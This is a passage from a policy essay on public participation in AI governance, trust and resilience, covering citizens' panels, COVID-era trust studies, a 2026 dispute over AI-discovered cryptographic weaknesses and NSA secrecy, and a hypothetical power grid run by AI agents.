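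The panel had a clearer effect on its members than on policy. Their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their fear that it threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Trust in the federal government rose only from 2.9 to 3.0, and trust in the European institutions slipped from 3.5 to 3.4. This result would worry O'Neill, since members came to trust AI much more even though AI companies had not changed their conduct. The members may have been correcting exaggerated fears, but they had also spent an afternoon on demonstrations of AI, and the invited experts and the oversight committee both included people from Microsoft. Without a comparison group, we can't tell what caused the change.

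A larger exercise came from industry. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum with 503 people from the United States and India, in samples meant to represent each country. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. The participants read briefing materials that academics and nonprofits had checked for balance, talked in small groups online, and questioned experts. They favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted agents to ask people directly about cultural norms instead of guessing from their location or language.

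A product team could use these findings immediately. But Meta calls the forum a step towards understanding what people expect, and does not commit to any changes. The questions were about how agents should behave, so the companies still decide how powerful the agents become and when to release them.

In May 2026 California opened Engaged California, the state's online deliberation programme, to all residents for a discussion of AI. According to Engaged California's *What we heard*, more than 2,700 people took part in surveys and live discussions. The state planned the discussions for a smaller group that reflected the California workforce, but it drew that group from people who had already signed up. Matching occupations can't remove the difference between people who volunteer to discuss AI and people who don't. Government Technology reported that the state used AI to help sort the comments.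 The AI could have missed unusual views, and officials could check this by having staff read a random sample of comments. The Belgian organisers ran a similar test and found that AI summaries largely agreed with the facilitators' notes, with a few details missing.

*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. An executive order directs state departments to apply the findings "to the extent practicable", according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. This is a firmer commitment than the Belgian panel received, but it gives departments wide discretion over what is practicable.

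| | Belgian panel | Industry forum | Engaged California |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | February–April 2024 | November 2025 | May–October 2026 |
| Participants | 60 | 503 | More than 2,700 |
| How they joined | Random invitation, then a balanced lottery | Representative samples in two countries | Anyone could sign up |
| Who ran it | A national government | A university, with six companies | A state government |
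| What decision-makers promised | To receive the report | To learn from the results | To use the findings where practicable |

The number of participants is a poor guide to an exercise's quality. The 60 Belgians were invited at random, and a larger group invited that way would represent the public more reliably than the 2,700 Californians, who chose to take part. Better exercises also include a control group. In October 2025 the Stanford lab had 254 people discuss Colorado's law on AI decisions and surveyed another 340 who took no part (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). If both groups change their minds equally, the news is a likelier cause than the discussion.

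### Can participation lend cover to decisions already made?

Critics of these exercises worry that an institution will hold one, praise the participants and then do what it had already planned. The timing in California looks awkward. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives 30 September as the deadline for signing the year's bills, but Newsom announced the findings on 13 October. He had signed the audit laws three weeks before the deadline and new worker protections on the day itself, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Officials may have seen the comments earlier, because people had been sending them since May. Still, the finished report can influence only later laws, and Newsom leaves office in January.

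Institutions that invite public participation only for show may lose support. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023), in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, ran a survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with when politicians decided alone, support for the political system tended to be higher when the government adopted a citizens' panel's recommendations and was lower when it didn't. France had this problem with its climate convention of 150 citizens. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many, and the members later rated its response 3.3 out of 10.

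This punishment works only if people hear what happened. The Belgian organisers invited journalists every weekend, but very few came, so the government could have ignored the panel with almost no consequences.

This objection is a good reason to set conditions in advance. An institution should hold the exercise before it decides, let participants consider whether to go ahead as well as how, and promise to answer each recommendation in public by a fixed date. Malkin and Alnemr ask similar questions about deliberative projects driven by big technology firms, examining who commissioned each project, what its remit was and what came of it (summarised in The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects*). Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further and proposes a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI, independent of both AI companies and national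 governments. Independence would prevent companies and governments from using the assembly as cover, but it may be easy to ignore if no government has agreed to heed it.

Ireland has a better record than most countries of acting on what citizens' assemblies recommend. After an assembly recommended changing the law on abortion, the government held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters approved the change. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland alone can't decide how American companies train their models, so the assembly would have most influence if it concentrated on the use of AI in schools, hospitals and public services.

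### Visible benefits in public services

Governments hope that useful AI services will win people over, because people can judge the benefits for themselves, such as getting a hospital appointment a month sooner.

Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports low public trust in the British government's use of AI. Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, had Opinium poll 2,050 UK adults in November 2025. Only 23% agreed that public bodies would use AI responsibly. In healthcare, 38% supported the use of AI and 31% opposed it, but in policing and criminal justice 28% supported it and 38% opposed it. When choosing between two views, 52% thought public consultation was required before the public sector introduces AI, while 20% thought experts were better placed to decide. Similarly, 46% thought public support should count for more than money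 in judging an AI tool, while 18% thought the reverse. Respondents didn't have to live with the consequences of their answers, though, and some might change their minds if the savings from a cheaper tool paid for more nurses.

Nesta also created an advisory label for what it calls AI social readiness. More than 100 members of the public, chosen to be representative, learn about a tool, discuss it and judge whether it is acceptable. Nesta has done this for Consult, which analyses responses to government consultations, and Magic Notes, which helps social workers take notes and write reports. After deliberating, 83% of participants felt positive about social workers using a note-taking tool like Magic Notes, while only 29% of people in the poll supported AI in social care.

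The figures of 29% and 83% don't show that deliberation raised support, because the poll asked different people about a much broader subject. It covered AI across social care, which might include deciding whether to take a child into care, while the participants were considering a tool for writing notes. The difference shows that a government learns little by asking about "AI in social care" and should ask about the tool it means to buy.

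A label like this fits O'Neill's argument well, because it concerns one tool and one use, and the participants can say no. But people can find a tool acceptable that works badly. A note-taking tool that invents a sentence about a parent's drinking could do great damage in a court case, and 100 citizens can't discover its error rate by discussing it. They need independent test results, and the label should expire when the developer changes the model.

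Good experiences may still build trust more slowly. In the OECD survey, people who were more familiar with AI were more optimistic about government AI, but this doesn't show that using AI causes trust. People who already like technology try it first and learn more about it, and Americans' confidence in AI companies hasn't grown even though their use of chatbots has risen quickly. A government could test whether use builds trust by introducing an AI tool in a random half of its job centres and comparing claimants' trust in the two halves a year later. It should include people the tool served badly, because they learn whether they can trust the service from how it treats them.

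### Sharing the economic gains

People have more reason to accept a technology if they get some of the money it makes. The Belgian panel argued that Europe instead pays for AI three times, because it buys foreign systems, it loses income as they take over workers' tasks, and the profits go abroad.

Alaska has the best-known scheme for sharing a windfall. The state puts part of its oil revenue into a fund and has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, recently between about $1,000 and $3,000. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, more than 80% said no. The vote is strong evidence that people will defend a payment they can see, but poor evidence of trust, because they were refusing to let their own government have the money. When the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis in 2016, opponents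 sued him.

A similar dividend from AI would be harder to design. Alaska's oil lay mostly under state land, so residents had an obvious claim to it and the state could measure how much was produced. AI companies earn profits all over the world and can move them between countries. If the American government taxed these companies and paid every American a dividend, a Kenyan clerk who lost her job to one of their models would get nothing from it.

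Companies can already share gains locally, for instance by paying in full for the power lines a data centre needs and lowering its neighbours' bills. But a poor town might accept the money and stop asking about its water supply. The company should therefore publish independent measurements of water use and pollution whether or not the town takes the payment, and the town should be able to enforce limits on both afterwards. Payments suit burdens like these, which people can measure and accept for a price. They are much less suited to the risk of a catastrophe, because paying everyone $1,000 a year would not make a company less likely to cause one.

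## Do resilience and legitimacy support each other or conflict?

Many defences against AI harm work only if people cooperate. Companies have to report security breaches, residents have to follow quarantine orders, and households have to use less electricity when the grid is short of power. People are more willing to do these things for an authority they accept, so legitimacy should make a society more resilient. A government that protects people well may also win their acceptance. But the two aims conflict when protecting people requires the government to act before consulting anyone, keep secrets or make the public pay.

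### Trust and cooperation in a crisis

The best-known evidence on trust in a crisis comes from COVID-19. Bollyky and colleagues estimated infections in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, correcting for under-reporting. They adjusted each country's infection rate for seasonality, altitude, population density, income and past exposure to similar viruses, then compared the adjusted rates with more than two dozen features of each country, one at a time. Only trust in government, trust between people and low corruption were clearly linked to lower infection rates.

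| | Trust in government | Trust in other people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in infection rates it explained | 7.4% | 16.5% |
| Fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level, assuming trust is the cause | 12.9% (range 5.7–17.8%) | 40.3% (range 24.3–51.4%) |

The often-quoted 40% figure is about trust between neighbours, not acceptance of an authority. The 13% figure is closer to perceived legitimacy and is still large.

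Trust plausibly supports resilience by making people more willing to follow public health measures. Among richer countries, those with more trust vaccinated more of their people. Bollyky and colleagues also cite surveys from Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people who trusted the government were more likely to keep their distance and accept vaccines.

But the study can't show that trust caused the difference. Trust between people is low where inequality and corruption are high, and either could be the real cause. Some of the trust surveys also date from as late as 2021, so a good response to the pandemic may have raised trust rather than resulted from it. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids this problem by using surveys from 2002 to 2018. It still found lower mortality where social trust was higher, but it also measured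 trust between people and suggests that inequality may be part of the explanation.

It also matters whom people trust. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that trust in health workers predicted more complete records of the pandemic, while trust in government did not. Liberia used local trust against Ebola by training pastors, imams and young community leaders to visit households daily and find patients. During an AI-assisted attack on payments, people might similarly trust their own bank more than a minister.

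There is less evidence that good protection earns acceptance. Dutch trust in parliament rose by 15 points early in the pandemic, before anyone could know whether the response had worked, and the gain later disappeared. Successful prevention is also hard to see. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that couldn't handle dates after 1999. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated the danger.

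### Speed

An AI agent can do a lot of damage before a public hearing could begin. Jackson points out that tightly connected systems leave little time to notice an error, let alone understand it. A grid operator who had to consult residents before isolating a hacked substation would probably lose the whole network.

People can agree beforehand on the rules for an emergency. Elected legislatures let firefighters break down doors without a public vote each time, and courts can punish abuse of that power. This works for emergencies that somebody has foreseen. In a new kind of emergency, officials will have to stretch an old rule or act without one, and explain themselves afterwards.

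Most decisions about resilience also allow weeks or months for consultation. Institutions that skip it may do so for secrecy rather than speed, as seems to have happened in a dispute over encryption in December 2026.

### Secrecy and the cryptography dispute

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to break it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. On 2 December, the National Security Agency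 (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, urged an immediate move to the new standards.

The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and there is a good case for this. OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, and a small hospital will probably take longer. If the methods were public, criminals could use them in the meantime. Criminals could also store intercepted messages now and read them once they had the method, and no later upgrade would protect those messages.

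But secrecy has left the public unable to tell even whether the government stopped the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work. Then *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause.

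VandeHei reports that the private talks began in the summer, so time pressure doesn't explain the lack of consultation. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" but still calls the government's approach smart and proactive. He may be right about the results, but voters can't judge a power they don't know about, and courts can't judge it unless a company sues.

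Secrecy can damage resilience too. In 2017 criminals spread the WannaCry ransomware with a stolen hacking tool widely attributed to the NSA. The tool exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly kept secret for years, and the attack forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. One proposal that Constantin describes would give the NSA a first look at new findings. WannaCry is a reason to be wary of that proposal, because an agency that breaks codes has a reason to leave some weaknesses unfixed.

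Restrictions on research are another drawback. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but warns in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that broad limits on using AI for cryptography could stifle independent research, leaving fewer people outside government able to design replacements or find flaws in them. He says colleagues have already had ordinary academic requests refused. On 8 December he reported that Anthropic had barred all customers from using Claude to develop new ways to break widely used encryption. Anthropic expected this to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, and acknowledged that it might block some legitimate work.

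The percentage of all sessions blocked can be very low even when most of one field's work is blocked. Suppose people run 10 million sessions in a week, of which cryptographers run 1,000. If the company blocked 600 sessions, that would be only 0.006% of the total, but it could be 60% of the cryptographers' sessions. The share of cryptography research sessions blocked would be a better measure.

Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, suggests a compromise in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She supports care in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest, but many others agree with her. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry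 clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts think research controls would hurt national security. Goldwasser's argument is weakest on theft, because a lab that keeps finding weaknesses accumulates valuable secrets, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal them.

Independent review could make some secrecy easier to accept. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers from universities and companies in several countries, advises on how to disclose a cryptographic break and whom to tell. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group launched in late November after online speculation about AI breakthroughs. However, it can review only what companies and the NSA choose to share.

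Much of the conflict disappears if the government decides separately whether to keep the methods secret and whether to keep its own powers secret. An attacker could use a description of the methods, but would gain almost nothing from learning who may order a pause, under which law and for how long. The public needs those facts to judge the government. Silence also has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

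### Who bears the burden

The encryption warning also revived an old complaint about resilience. The commentator Graham Lovelace objected that AI companies had rushed to show what their models could do and left governments, businesses and ordinary people to deal with the consequences. The political theorist Jonathan Joseph made a similar argument in 2013, that resilience policy tends to shift responsibility from the state to individuals. In New Orleans, after Hurricane Katrina and the BP oil spill, the lawyer Tracie Washington asked people to stop calling her resilient, because the word seemed to permit someone to harm her again.

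Lovelace's charge is partly unfair, because the weaknesses were always in the mathematics and a hostile government might have found them first and kept them secret. But hospitals that have to replace their encryption years early must still pay for it.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 386 experts in 2026 for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI*. Most thought that individual grit and adapting after the fact would not be enough, and they wanted institutions to act first. This is a sensible answer to critics who say resilience means leaving individuals to cope, but it doesn't settle which institutions should pay.

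An invented example shows why national totals can hide the problem. AI earns a company's shareholders £100 million and causes £60 million of damage in a town, so the country gains £40 million. The town then spends £20 million on defences, which halve the damage to £30 million. The country's gain rises to:

£100m − £30m − £20m = £50m

Resilience has worked, but the town is still £50 million worse off and the shareholders have paid nothing. If the company paid for both the defences and the remaining damage, the town would lose nothing and the shareholders would still keep £50 million. Jackson, who argues for resilience in terms of net benefit, says he leaves out how such gains and losses are distributed within a country.

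The organisation best placed to act is often not the one that should pay. For example, only a hospital can replace its own encryption, but someone else can fund the work.

### Who pays for resilience work

The OpenAI Foundation is among the largest funders of resilience to AI, and its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. If a strict liability law reduced the stake's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than the $1 billion in grants it approved for all its programmes in the eight months to early December. It therefore has a financial reason to prefer research on detecting outbreaks to research on making AI companies pay for harm.

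There is no public evidence that the Foundation has rejected a project for this reason, and faster outbreak detection saves lives whoever pays for it. The Foundation's defenders can also argue that money from AI should pay for protection against AI. But a donor chooses what to fund and can stop at any time. Safeguards like SecureBio's protect a grantee's findings, but they don't help with research questions that are never funded. The Foundation could reduce this problem by giving part of the money to an independent panel that chooses both the subjects and the recipients. As the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, it could also reduce the risk directly by making the company more cautious.

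### A power company puts AI agents in charge of its grid

Suppose a power company that supplies 400,000 homes wants AI agents to balance supply and demand and reroute electricity when a line fails. The agents would save £12 million a year, or £30 a home, if the company dismissed its control-room staff. Keeping enough staff to run the grid by hand, and giving them regular practice, would cost £4 million a year and reduce the saving to £20 a home.

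One winter evening, a faulty update makes the agents disconnect half the homes. Trained staff could restore power in 2 hours. Without them, the company needs 48 hours to bring in outside engineers.

| Version | Saving per home | Home-hours without power | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient and accepted | £20 | 400,000 | A third of the possible saving |
| Resilient but imposed | £20 | 400,000 | Residents' say, and a way to challenge the company |
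| Popular but fragile | £30 | 9.6 million | A fallback, and residents who know it is missing |
| Fragile and imposed | £30 | 9.6 million | A fallback, and residents' say |

If such a failure happens once every ten years, the staff prevent an average of 920,000 home-hours of power cuts a year, at a cost of about £4.35 for each home-hour. Many households would gladly pay that in winter.

In the resilient but imposed version, the company and a minister agree the plan in private. Power returns quickly, but the company alone has decided which districts to cut off first, and residents of a poor suburb find that they are always first. Lack of consent can also weaken the grid later. Suppose homes use all the power, supply falls 6% short in a cold week, and the company asks every home to use 20% less. It needs 30% of homes to do so. If 40% do because they think the rules are fair, demand falls by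 8% and nobody loses power. If only 15% do, demand falls by 3% and the company has to disconnect some homes to keep the rest supplied.

The popular but fragile version is the most deceptive. The company holds meetings, promises that engineers will stay in control and wins a local vote by a wide margin. But the two remaining engineers have never run the grid by hand, so the company has little more than perceived legitimacy. Even if voters knew the power was fragile and chose it because it was cheap, a patient on a home ventilator who had voted against it would still bear the risk.

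The version that is both fragile and imposed might get repaired sooner than one that is fragile but accepted, because angry residents have a reason to demand an inspection, while satisfied residents may see no need for one until the power fails.

### Designs that serve both aims

A manual fallback keeps the power on, and it also makes consent meaningful, because residents and regulators can't realistically withdraw their permission if a company can't run the grid without AI. Surprise tests with published recovery times would reveal a popular but fragile system before it failed on a winter evening. A fallback matters even more because few companies seem ready to supervise AI agents. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing agents.

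Emergency powers that expire let officials act quickly without keeping the power indefinitely. A law could let a regulator take AI agents offline, or pause a line of research, for 30 days, after which a court or legislature would have to approve any extension. Expiry dates alone are not enough. The US Congress put them on several surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks, then renewed the powers repeatedly before three of them lapsed in 2020. Renewal should therefore require new evidence, and the public should at least know that the power is in use.

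Public review afterwards suits decisions that really need secrecy. In the cryptography case, the government could record its reasons now and schedule their publication for when most important systems have moved to the new standards. Outside experts with security clearance could postpone publication if the danger remained, but not cancel it. These experts would need the power to demand documents, since Robodebt officials misled an ombudsman who relied on what they told him. The NSA shouldn't choose the experts, because they would be judging its conduct.

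Making those who create the risk pay the cost would address much of the complaint about burdens and give companies a reason to create less risk. For harm that victims can't trace to a company, a levy would work better than compensation. The United States used a tax on each barrel of oil to build a fund that pays for cleaning up spills when the polluter is unknown or can't pay. A similar levy on AI companies could pay for encryption upgrades at small hospitals and control-room staff at small utilities, with a public body choosing the projects. Setting the rate would be difficult because the risk from a model is much harder to measure than a quantity of oil.
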